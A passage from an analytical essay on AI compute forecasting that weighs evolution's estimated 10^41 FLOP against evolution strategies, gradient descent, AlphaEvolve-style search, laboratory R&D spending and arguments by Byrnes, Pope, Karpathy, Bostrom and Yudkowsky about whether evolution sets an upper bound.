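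*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) counted the operations that an evolution strategy and GRPO used to fine-tune a model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks. After 100 steps, the evolution strategy had used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO and scored higher on arithmetic, mathematics and reading comprehension. It scored higher on chemistry only in the 300-step run, which used about 11 times as much computation as GRPO. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) also describes standard evolution strategies as computationally intensive.

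In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead gave GRPO and an evolution strategy equal computation. GRPO improved the models more when they had one attempt at each question. The evolution strategy did better when they had 16 or 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. So even on one task, c can be above or below 1, depending on how success is measured.

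Comparing methods by running time can also mislead about how much computation they use. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which gives each copy of the model a random change that takes very little memory to store and very little computation to apply. On Countdown, EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy while GRPO reached 23% on the same hardware in the same time. EGGROLL has no backward pass, so a GPU had enough memory to generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. EGGROLL generated about eleven times as many answers over the whole run and, allowing for GRPO's extra work on each answer, probably used nearly three times as many operations.

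### Why so few copies are enough

On the round bowl, the number of trials grew with the number of parameters, so 30 copies should be hopeless for 4 billion. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, worked out how large the error is. For an ordinary evolution strategy, and a score that changes in proportion to the parameters over small distances:

squared error / squared length of the true slope = (n + 1) / N

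Here n is the number of parameters in one block of the network, and N is the number of random directions the program tries. A typical block in a model with 8 billion parameters has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 17 million, parameters. With 30 directions, the error is about 750 times as long as the true slope.

But the error is spread over 17 million dimensions, and in any one of them it is only about 0.18 times the length of the slope. If the score depends mostly on a few directions, the network drifts a long way in the others with little effect on the task, while its movement in the useful directions accumulates.

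This matches what Hoy and colleagues measured. Their theory treats the drift as a random walk whose squared length after T steps is α²nT/N, where α is the step size and n now counts all the parameters. For their model and settings, that gives a length of about 87. The measured length after training on Countdown was 87.28, compared with 1.00 for GRPO. Almost all the movement was probably drift, but it could still affect other abilities. After all four tasks, the evolved model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen slightly.

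So many directions are unimportant because of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model is trained to predict text. A model that can already do arithmetic and process English needs only a small adjustment to use these abilities for Countdown. Some altered copies will also solve a few more puzzles than others, so selection can favor them, whereas every copy of an untrained network would score zero. Ba and colleagues found that larger pretrained models need smaller populations, the opposite of what one would expect from the parameter count alone.

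Gradient descent had done that preparation. Hoy and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, which its developers had trained on about 36 trillion tokens, and training on that many takes roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Biological evolution did not start from anything pretrained.

### Training from nothing

Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time. Training worked best with a population of 1,048,576 copies per step. A population of two, which is enough for some kinds of fine-tuning, did much worse on the same data.

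The largest evolutionary run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as training a network of the same depth and width by gradient descent. It reached a lower error, 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, so matching the other network's error would have taken fewer GPU-hours. But the two networks had different designs, and the evolved one used only small whole numbers, which computers process faster.

The ratio is much larger when counted in operations, which are the better measure for a comparison with 10^41 FLOP. Each step used 16 passages of text. Gradient descent had to process each passage once, which takes about three times the computation of a forward pass. If each of the million copies processed just one passage, the evolution strategy used about 22,000 times as many operations as gradient descent. The ratio of 180 is probably smaller because such a small network leaves most of a GPU idle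 during ordinary training.

These ratios also depend on how good the evolutionary program is. EGGROLL made large populations about a hundred times faster to run, but it tested every random change twice, once forwards and once in reverse. Kaya and Hashemi instead tested each change once and compared it with the average of the other copies, which halved the squared error for the same number of tests. In about 29 hours, their version made 523 updates to a 14-billion-parameter model, while EGGROLL made 200. Their model scored 52.8% on a mathematics test, compared with 44.7% for EGGROLL's. Engineers are still finding savings like these, so a measured value of c reflects the best artificial evolution available that year.

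### Mutations written by a language model

In another group of systems, selection works much as before but a language model writes the mutations. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, starts from a computer program and a way to score it. A language model receives some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and suggests changes to the code. AlphaEvolve runs the new programs, stores the good ones and repeats the process.

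DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on the best known result on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. A scheduling rule it improved recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average, and faster code it produced cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

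AlphaEvolve's language model has learned from a great deal of human code which changes to a program are likely to make sense. The system then selects programs as evolution would, keeping those that score well and building the next changes on them. Both the language model and the selection contribute, since in DeepMind's tests AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a smaller language model, and also when it kept returning to the original program instead of building on improved ones.

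Better suggestions greatly reduce the number of trials. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, used millions of language model suggestions per problem, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) took about 150 to reach a record result for packing 26 circles into a square, a problem also used to test AlphaEvolve. The problems differ in difficulty, so these counts don't establish a trend.

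The trial counts also leave out the computation needed to produce each suggestion. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, as much as the nerves of 20,000 worms compute in their lifetimes. Some suggestions are themselves search programs that test huge numbers of candidates when they run. The counts also omit the language model's training, which makes its mutations better than random ones. A thousandfold drop in trials therefore doesn't mean a thousandfold rise in c. These systems belong on the engineers' side of the comparison, because they are an example of people using selection where it helps and replacing the wasteful part.

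### Hobbhahn's 3%

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn argued for cutting the evolution anchor's weight. He gave it 3% in two versions of his forecast and 5% in a third, which he called his independent impression. His reasons were that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms and that engineers can skip large parts of evolution by building human knowledge into their systems.

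The experiments support the first reason where engineers can calculate slopes, as in pretraining. They give it little support where both methods learn from a score, because the ratio in those cases has mostly stayed between 1 and 11. They hardly test the second reason, because people usually choose the same kind of network and the same task for both sides of a comparison. The shared parameters in the search for network designs come closest to testing it, and they suggest that human knowledge can help at least as much as slopes do.

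It's less clear why inefficiency should reduce the anchor's weight. If gradient descent is a thousand times as efficient, the natural correction is to divide 10^41 by a thousand and leave the weight unchanged. That gives 10^38 FLOP, the median of Cotra's long-horizon hypothesis. Reducing the weight makes more sense if nobody knows what to divide by, which is roughly the case.

### What artificial evolution leaves out

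All of this assumes that artificial evolution needs about as much computation as natural evolution would for the same task. *A biological perspective on evolutionary computation* (Miikkulainen and Forrest, 2021) gives three reasons to doubt this.

Artificial populations are small and under strong selection. Programmers want quick results, so they discard anything that doesn't score well, and the population soon settles on one kind of solution. Large natural populations under weak selection keep many mutations that do nothing or are slightly harmful, some of which later become part of something useful. Harmless mutations are common in software too. When researchers randomly changed working code, 30–40% of the changes did not affect the test results.

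Most evolutionary algorithms also store the solution directly, with one number in the genome for each parameter of a neural network. DNA instead guides a long process of growth in which cells affect one another and respond to their surroundings. Programmers have tried to imitate this growth with indirect encodings, but these often do no better than direct ones.

Finally, unlike natural evolution, artificial evolution has never produced a major transition, such as the step from single cells to animals or from animals to societies with language. In one project, simulated creatures evolved to run, turn and hit. They then combined these skills into pursuit and attack, and eventually into a choice between fighting and fleeing, but people arranged each step. Biologists can describe the natural transitions but can't say how they happened, so programmers don't know what to copy.

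These differences could raise or lower c. Weak selection in a huge population improves a score slowly, so natural selection would probably do worse than an evolution strategy on Countdown. On a problem that takes natural selection hundreds of millions of years, the artificial version might get stuck and never finish, however much computation it had. Comparing engineers with that version would make c look infinite, even though natural selection succeeded.

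### From 10^21 to 10^41

The table gives the computation that evolutionary search used for each unit used by the other method, at roughly similar results.

| Task | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games (Salimans and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | about 1 to 3 |
| Handwritten digits (OpenAI) | Gradient descent | up to 1,000 |
| Network designs (Real and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | about 1 |
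| Network designs (Real and colleagues) | *DARTS* | about 300 |
| Countdown (Qiu and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | often below 0.2, counting examples |
| Four fine-tuning tasks (Hoy and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | at most 3.7 on three, 3.7 to 11 on one |
| Fine-tuning for reasoning (Ba and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | near 1, depending on the measure |
| Small language model from nothing (Sarkar and colleagues) | Gradient descent | 180 in GPU-hours, about 20,000 in operations |

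The bottom row most closely resembles evolution's task because it starts from scratch, but its network was tiny. A Transformer of that depth and width has about 5 million parameters. In theory, the ratio keeps growing with the number of parameter directions that affect performance, but we don't know how fast because nobody has trained a large language model from scratch with an evolutionary algorithm.

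The search for network designs was one of the larger experiments here, and at its GPUs' top speed it used about 10^21 FLOP. Evolution's total is twenty orders of magnitude greater. Suppose that c is 1,000 for a search of 10^21 FLOP and grows as a power of the search's size:

c = 1,000 × (E / 10^21)^s

| s | c when E is 10^41 | What engineers would need (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^3 | 10^38 |
| 0.25 | 10^8 | 10^33 |
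| 0.5 | 10^13 | 10^28 |

These values of s range from Cotra's long-horizon median down to her lifetime median, and no experiment has measured s. To measure it, researchers would have to train networks of many sizes from scratch by both methods, stopping the two networks of each size at the same error. Even then, the result would apply to tasks that people already know how to score, such as predicting text, whereas nobody chose a task for natural selection.

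## Which part of AI development corresponds to evolution

In most of those experiments, people had already chosen the network, the task and the training method before either search began, but nobody made those choices for natural selection. If those choices are part of the engineers' search, a forecaster should compare evolution's 10^41 FLOP with more than the computation in one training run, though it isn't obvious how much more. The forecaster could also count the experiments that led to that run, the rest of the research field, or researchers' own thinking.

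### From one training run to a whole field

The training of GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI released in early 2025, can serve as an example of a single run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip averaged 30% of its peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, the midpoints of those ranges give a total of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

A model's final training run comes at the end of a long development process. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they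 went public, and their estimated shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The $5 billion is partly a guess. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion.

At $2 per hour for an H100, $5 billion buys about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. As a check, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. Excluding the share that served users, that comes to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for 2024. So OpenAI's R&D that year used roughly ten times as much computation as GPT-4.5's final run. Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the true multiple may be lower.

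By the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet had grown to 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI used about half of that year's computation, or about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, for R&D. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100s. If the other four grew as fast as OpenAI and used the same share of their computation for R&D, all five together used about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP for R&D in 2025.

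Counting every AI chip in the world gives an upper limit on the computation the field has used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. The stock tripled that year. If it also tripled in each earlier year, the chips had done about 10^29 FLOP in total by then, though much of that went to answering chatbot users and choosing which posts to show people.

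The researchers' own thinking adds surprisingly little. On Cotra's central figure, a brain performs as many FLOP/s as an H100 at top speed, so

thinking = researchers × 10^15 FLOP/s × working seconds

One researcher's brain performs about 7 × 10^21 FLOP in a working year of 2,000 hours, or 7.2 million seconds. If we assume a laboratory has 2,000 researchers, their brains perform 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's R&D computation in 2025. If the whole history of AI research took a million researcher-years, which is a guess, the researchers' brains performed 7 × 10^27 FLOP in total.

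The balance looks very different when measured in money. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year* reports that OpenAI spent about $19 billion on R&D in 2025. Epoch AI cites media reports that the company's cloud computing cost $16 billion, about half of which would have been for R&D. That leaves about $11 billion of R&D spending for everything else, presumably a large part of it for people. Their ideas can easily save more FLOP than their brains perform. An idea that saves 1% of GPT-4.5's training run saves 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what a 32-year-old researcher's brain has performed since birth.

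| What the forecaster sets against evolution | FLOP |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5's final training run | 2 × 10^26 |
| OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 | about 2 × 10^27 |
| A million researcher-years of thinking | 7 × 10^27 |
| R&D computing at five laboratories in 2025 | about 1.5 × 10^28 |
| Everything the world's AI chips had done by the end of 2025 | about 10^29 |
| Everything human brains have ever done | about 10^35 |
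| The same, plus the evolution that produced those brains | about 10^41 |

These are amounts people have already used, not estimates of what a general AI requires. Counting every AI chip in the world instead of one training run adds less than three orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the conversion factor, c.

The large jumps come in the last two rows, where the comparison becomes circular. If engineers have to account for the evolution of their own brains, then everything people make, however simple, requires at least 10^41 FLOP. A useful comparison has to stop before those rows. Cotra stopped at one training run, which makes sense for estimating what a developer will have to pay for, but on OpenAI's figures the developer should expect to pay for about ten times that much computation.

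### Evolution as the search for a learner

The totals don't settle which part of the engineers' work resembles natural selection. The obvious candidate is gradient descent. Natural selection edited genomes until they produced good brains, and gradient descent edits a network's parameters until the network performs well. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021), Steven Byrnes rejects this match, because a brain goes on learning after natural selection has finished with it. He proposes another:

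| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that defines and trains the network |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained network |

Natural selection doesn't appear in this table. The engineers have taken over its job by writing the code.

One of Byrnes's reasons is the size of the genome. It holds less than a gigabyte, while the human neocortex has over 100 trillion synapses, so nearly everything an adult knows must come from learning. He later added that the number of synapses doesn't translate directly into stored information, but he thinks the conclusion holds even under very cautious assumptions. He also points to how engineers have imitated nature in the past. People who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics, then built and tested machines, rather than breeding generations of body plans and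 keeping the ones that flew best.

Byrnes's most useful argument for estimating computation is that an automated search works well for finding something that takes little computation to run and is too complicated for people to write. A program that labels photographs is an example, since a computer can run it thousands of times a second and nobody can write down everything that makes a truck look like a truck. Learning algorithms are the opposite, because a single trial can occupy a supercomputer for weeks but the algorithm itself may rest on a few simple principles. Byrnes expects that if each trial took months, programmers would look at what went wrong, form a hypothesis and test it on something small rather than leave a blind search running for decades.

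He adds that a learner found by blind search would probably run slowly. If the learner needed to sort a list, for example, the search might find a way to do it with matrix multiplication. A programmer who knew that the learner was sorting could use ordinary code that runs far faster.

AutoML-Zero, the program that evolved learning rules from basic mathematical operations, is a partial exception, but it worked on tiny tasks. If Byrnes is right, Cotra's evolution hypothesis is mistaken in comparing the 10^41 FLOP to a training run, which corresponds to one lifetime of learning. Natural selection would instead correspond to the research that came before the training run. That research depends heavily on insight, so FLOP are a poor measure of it.

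### Learning that dies with the animal

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) uses the same two levels to argue against a different inference. Some writers on AI risk expect a sudden leap in AI's abilities, like the one humans made when they developed civilisation. Pope argues that the human leap happened because culture began to preserve what people learned, a cause that AI development lacks. Most animals learn all their lives, but the learning is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the population's genes reaches the next generation. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Once culture preserved even a ten-thousandth of this learning, knowledge could build up about 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

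AI developers don't lose learning on that scale. They spend only a minority of their R&D computing on final runs, but they keep the models those runs produce and can apply what they learn from experiments to the next run. This suggests that engineers should need less computation than evolution's total, which includes all the learning that was lost when animals died. But the correction is smaller than Pope's numbers suggest, because he describes animals with large, adaptable brains, and almost all of the 10^41 FLOP comes from worms, which don't learn much.

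Pope also doubted that OpenAI had used as much computation on tuning GPT-4's design and training as on the final training run. Denain and Wu's figures suggest he was wrong, although they are for 2024 and include work unrelated to tuning any particular model. Pope's main argument holds either way, because it depends only on the ratio of tuning computation to final-run computation being far below a billion.

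Pope rejects the comparison even when programmers take the place of natural selection. In a reply to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he argued that the factors that lead programmers to choose a training method are very different from those that led natural selection to one, so he sees nothing useful to infer from one about the other. Mowshowitz had objected that we would surely expect something different from AI if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress to develop, so the actual history is evidence of some kind.

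They were arguing about sudden leaps, and Pope's position is stronger on that question than it would be on how much computation is needed. A leap depends on how a particular process stores what it learns. The computation a search needs also depends on how hard the target is to find, and some of that difficulty is the same for programmers as it was for natural selection.

### How much of the brain is innate?

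Byrnes's mapping depends on brains learning most of what they know. In his reply to CuriousApe11, he acknowledges that others think learning within a lifetime matters less. He gives the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby as examples and thinks Yudkowsky is closer to their view than to his own.

Newborn animals are good evidence for that school. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy, an AI researcher, gave the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of being born. It can't have learned to do that by trial and error, so natural selection must have encoded the ability in DNA, though Karpathy says he has no idea how.

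If much of human intelligence is innate in this way, a training run has to produce what a child learns and some of what natural selection produced. The small genome limits how much can be innate, but even a little could have taken a lot of computation to find. Evolution used about 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP for each bit the human genome can hold. At that average rate, one kilobyte of genetic information specifying the brain would account for about 10^35 FLOP.

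A view between the two schools is that the innate part mostly directs what the brain learns. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, describes Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The essay's writer had earlier proposed that natural selection gave the brain many specialised cost functions, each of which trains a different part of the cortex. A cost function measures how badly a learner is doing, as the error does in gradient descent. Engineers use much simpler cost functions, such as a model's error in predicting the next word. How much of natural selection's work they can skip depends partly on whether these simpler functions are good enough.

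### One life, or a hundred million

Cotra's lifetime, genome and evolution hypotheses match different views of what engineers still have to find. Each total is roughly a number of lives multiplied by the computation in one life:

| Hypothesis | What the search has to find | Lives | FLOP per life | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, unadjusted | What one person learns | 1 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
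| Genome | A compact design for a learner, found efficiently | about 10^8 | 10^25 | about 10^33 |
| Evolution | A design for a learner, found as natural selection found it | 10^31 | 10^10 | 10^41 |

The lifetime figure, about 10^24 FLOP, is a brain's 10^15 FLOP/s multiplied by about 10^9 seconds. It is the right estimate if training corresponds to growing up and engineers already have a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computation and wasn't a human-level AI. Alexander reasoned in Astral Codex Ten that if 10^24 FLOP were enough, somebody should have built a human-level AI by accident, and that the calculation probably fails because people aren't born as blank slates. Cotra's median for this hypothesis was about 10^28 FLOP because she allowed for human designs being about a thousand times less efficient than the brain and ruled out very low requirements.

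The genome hypothesis assumes that engineers will search for a compact design that grows into a large brain, as natural selection did. The design has 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the genome. Each trial lasts about a human generation, or 10^9 seconds, and the model performs 10^16 FLOP per second, so a budget of 10^33 FLOP allows about 100 million trials. Natural selection acted on 10^23 times as many lives, although most of these were the lives of worms.

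A hundred million trials is optimistic, because it is fewer than one per parameter. Cotra based her rule for the number of examples on networks trained with gradients, but nobody can calculate the gradient of an adult's success with respect to its genome. On the round bowl, a mutation search needed about 11 trials per parameter to get ten times closer to the best design. At that rate, training under the genome hypothesis would need nearly 10^10 lives and 10^35 FLOP.

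Alexander raises more basic doubts in Astral Codex Ten. The Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times the size of ours, and much of the human genome concerns things like kidneys. Each candidate genome must also grow into a brain before anybody can test it. Byrnes's argument about slow trials applies here too, since programmers who could simulate 100 million lives would learn more by studying the first few.

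According to Alexander, Yudkowsky thinks AI training should be compared to something between evolution, where blind chance eventually finds good things, and a human childhood. That is probably right, but the range covers 17 orders of magnitude of computation.

### What engineers inherit

Natural selection had no finished brain to work from, whereas engineers can study working brains, think with their own, and use an enormous amount of text that people have written. Byrnes adds that AI programmers start in a culture full of ideas. Early humans had little reason to share ideas before others listened, or to listen before others shared them.

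This inheritance could let engineers skip the early part of evolution's search and do the rest in a similar way. That would still leave a lot of computation. Cotra's estimate spreads nerve activity evenly over 600 million years. If engineers could begin with the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, which lived perhaps six million years ago, 1% of the total would remain, or 10^39 of the 10^41 FLOP.

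Inheritance reduces the computation needed far more if it lets a system copy results instead of searching for them. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. If people wrote one token a second, their brains used about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP while writing it, 400 times as much computation as Meta used to train the model. (This is very rough, since web text contains repetition and machines wrote some of it.) Making the discoveries they wrote about took far more. Training on the text gives the model some of those discoveries without repeating the computation that produced them.

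AI companies also copy one another. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can find out what works from publications, rumours or the leaders' own models. Data from three companies aren't enough to confirm this. MiniMax fits the pattern, since it spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, and Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. At OpenAI's ratio, avoiding every experiment would reduce total computation by only a factor of about ten, unless copying also reduced the computation needed for the final run. The brain is harder to copy than an AI model, because nobody can read its learning algorithm or get it to explain how it works.

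Inheritance can't increase the computation engineers need, because they are free to ignore whatever they inherit. It therefore only strengthens the case for using evolution's total as an upper bound. But it makes that total less useful as a point estimate, because you can't work out how much effort it takes to copy something from the effort it took to create it. The comparison with evolution would become relevant again if copying took AI only part of the way and systems had to discover the rest for themselves.

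### Karpathy, Sutton and the value of text

Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution" in Patel's interview. He means that it is a practical way to give a model a lot of built-in knowledge and intelligence before it learns by reinforcement. He thinks companies are building something more like ghosts than animals, because the models learn by imitating what people have put on the internet. He doesn't think companies are repeating evolution, which he says he wouldn't know how to do.

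Patel objected that evolution gives an animal an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining gives the model knowledge but also builds circuits that can learn and solve problems. He would like researchers to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

The circuits that let language models learn from a prompt are the best evidence that a training run does some of what evolution did. Language models can learn from examples in a prompt while their parameters stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given several pairs of numbers that lie on a line, a suitably trained model can predict the next one. Gradient descent found the algorithm for this without anyone writing it, and Karpathy recalls research suggesting that the algorithm may resemble a small gradient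 descent inside the network. Patel calculated that one version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token of training text. It uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in a prompt, about 35 million times as much.

Byrnes recognised that GPT-3 might be an exception to his claim that people design all learning algorithms, but he doubted that a model with fixed parameters could keep building on what it had learned indefinitely. His table therefore seems right about who designs the training process but incomplete about what training produces, since pretraining is partly like learning within a lifetime and partly like evolution's search for a learning algorithm.

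Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, puts much less value on the inherited text. In Patel's earlier interview with him, *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he argues that a system should learn from the results of its own actions as it pursues goals. He considers language models a poor starting point because they mostly mimic people and have no ground truth, meaning nothing in the world shows them whether they were right. Karpathy tells Patel that Sutton wants to build animals, ideally with a single algorithm that learns everything from experience. Karpathy objects that animals don't learn everything from experience, because evolution has already given them so much.

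Karpathy's work supports him on this point. Before good language models existed, he tried at OpenAI to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that pressed keys at random almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from, however much computation he used. Researchers now train such agents successfully by starting from a language model. This shows that text is valuable at the beginning of training, but not how far a model can get without learning from its own actions.

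Patel later took a position between the two on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but weren't a dead end for civilisation. He expects language models to reach general intelligence first and then build successors that work much as Sutton wants. If he is right, inherited text reduces the computation needed for the first general AI, and later systems will use most of the computation needed to learn from experience.

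### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do some of this work. In an early example, AlphaEvolve improved the training of Google's Gemini models. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported very rapid growth in demand for the leading models, particularly for coding, which is a large part of an AI researcher's job.

If the even split still held at the end of 2025, about 870,000 of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100s were available for R&D. At 30% of top speed, those chips would perform as many FLOP in a year as the brains of 1.1 million people working 2,000 hours each, which is over 500 times the 2,000 researchers assumed earlier. This doesn't mean that OpenAI has a million artificial researchers, because the chips also have to run the experiments and a model may get less from each FLOP than a brain does.

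A forecaster can leave human thinking out of the engineers' total because it adds less than 1% to a laboratory's computation. But if a laboratory used half of its R&D chips to run AI researchers, their thinking would make up half of its R&D computation and would have to be counted. The computation used to train those AI researchers would arguably belong in the total too, though one trained model can be used on many projects.

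Using AI systems for AI research also makes c harder to treat as a fixed number. In the three-factor model, the computation that engineers need falls as their knowledge grows. If AI systems produce some of that knowledge, it grows faster when laboratories use more computation, and c rises with it. Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve at a steady rate, with no such feedback. Unlike natural selection, AI systems searching for learning algorithms can read the code, form hypotheses and run small tests. Byrnes's objection that each trial takes too much computation for a blind search therefore doesn't apply to them.

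Pope and Mowshowitz disagree about how much AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress. Pope accepts that such systems could produce rapid gains, but he expects a smaller jump than the one culture gave humans, because developers waste far less than a billion times the computation they use well. Mowshowitz thinks the process closely resembles humans learning to train other humans, and he asks why many fast copies of a human-level researcher wouldn't speed up research by orders of magnitude.

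The answer depends partly on how much of research is thinking and how much is waiting for experimental results. In 2025, OpenAI already used about 300 times as much computation for R&D as the brains of 2,000 researchers would have performed at work. If researchers need most of the experiments run with that computation, faster thinking will speed up progress mainly by helping them choose better experiments.

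## Whether evolution sets an upper bound

A forecaster may be able to say whether evolution or human engineering needs more computation without knowing the size of the difference. If engineers found no better method, they could imitate natural selection and leave out much of its wasted computation. On this argument, they would need at most 10^41 FLOP, even if the method they eventually use has nothing in common with evolution.

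### From Chalmers to Cotra

Moravec made an early version of the argument in 1976. He wrote that because evolution had produced intelligent animals, people should be confident of matching them soon, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible.

The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. He noted several possible objections, including that evolution might have needed enormous luck or a history too complicated to duplicate. He still thought the argument made a reasonable initial case that AI is achievable, but he didn't estimate how much computation it would take.

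In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described two ways people used evolution to argue that AI is feasible. Some reason that intelligence can't be very hard to design if a blind process produced it, so engineers will work out their own design. Others reason that engineers could run evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers until they got a similar result. Only the second argument leads to an upper bound in FLOP, because it describes a procedure whose computation somebody can estimate.

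Bostrom gave such an estimate in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He started with 10^19 insects, assumed each had 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. He estimated that simulating those neurons over a billion years of evolution in a single year would take a computer running at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, depending mostly on how detailed the simulation of each neuron is. Over the year, that comes to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP, so Cotra's total is near the low end of his range.

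Bostrom thought that evolution at best puts an upper bound on how hard intelligence is to design, and that the bound might be far beyond what people can do. Cotra was more willing to rely on the bound, giving a probability of about 90% that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. Karnofsky, in *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, called the evolution anchor "a particularly conservative soft upper bound".

### What engineers could leave out

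The case for a bound depends on engineers being able to run evolution more cheaply than nature did. Bostrom and Cotra name several ways to do that:

- Engineers could select for intelligence alone. In nature, a bigger brain needs more food and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it.
- They wouldn't need immune systems or a metabolism. Animals and their parasites have spent hundreds of millions of years adapting to each other, and computers run on electricity.
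- They could set a series of gradually harder tests, which would help a population that had got stuck on a mediocre design.
- They could stop producing mutations that had always proved fatal.
- They could choose the size of the population, which in nature depends on the food supply.

Bostrom didn't know how much all this would save. He wrote that it could be five orders of magnitude, or ten, or twenty-five.

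The largest saving may come from a smaller population, and we can estimate it roughly. Cotra's total includes every animal on Earth, but at any one time our ancestors all belonged to a single species. Suppose this species always had 100,000 members. Our ancestors have been primates for roughly the past 60 million years, and 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of the human figure, is a generous estimate for most of their brains.

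10^5 animals × 10^14 FLOP/s × 2 × 10^15 seconds = 2 × 10^34 FLOP

Earlier ancestors add little because their brains were small. Even if a population of 10^15 wormlike ancestors had persisted for the whole 600 million years, it would add only 10^35 FLOP. So simulating one line of descent takes about a millionth of the computation needed to simulate everything.

Engineers probably couldn't make all of this saving, because nobody could have picked out our ancestors in advance. There were many other wormlike species, and their descendants include today's worms. If engineers had to follow a thousand lines of descent before one led to intelligence, they would need about 10^38 FLOP, which is still well under Cotra's total.

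A programmer could also save computation by shortening the animals' simulated lives, skipping the hours in which nothing important happens. This is harder with animals that learn, since a young ape may take years to show whether it is cleverer than its siblings.

### Does Yudkowsky accept the bound?

In the dialogue, Yudkowsky tells the forecaster of 2006 that the total computation used by evolution is irrelevant. He later says that this total was "predictably, a directional overestimate", and that he thought so at the time. He hadn't foreseen gradient descent, but he reasoned that re-running evolution is an "insanely costly" approach that appeals to people mainly because they can propose it without knowing how to design a mind. He says knowledge is "a ratchet that usually only turns one way", so somebody was bound to find a method that needed less computation.

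If a figure is predictably too high, the true requirement is probably below it, so the figure is a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky therefore does seem to accept evolution's total as an upper bound on the computation engineers will need. He comes close to saying so when he imagines giving the researchers of 1960 a computer of unlimited power. He says they knew so little about minds that the way to get a general AI quickly with the least computation might have been a huge evolutionary tournament between programs, using 10^43 operations. He thinks that learning about gradient descent has since lowered the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, towards the computation of a single brain.

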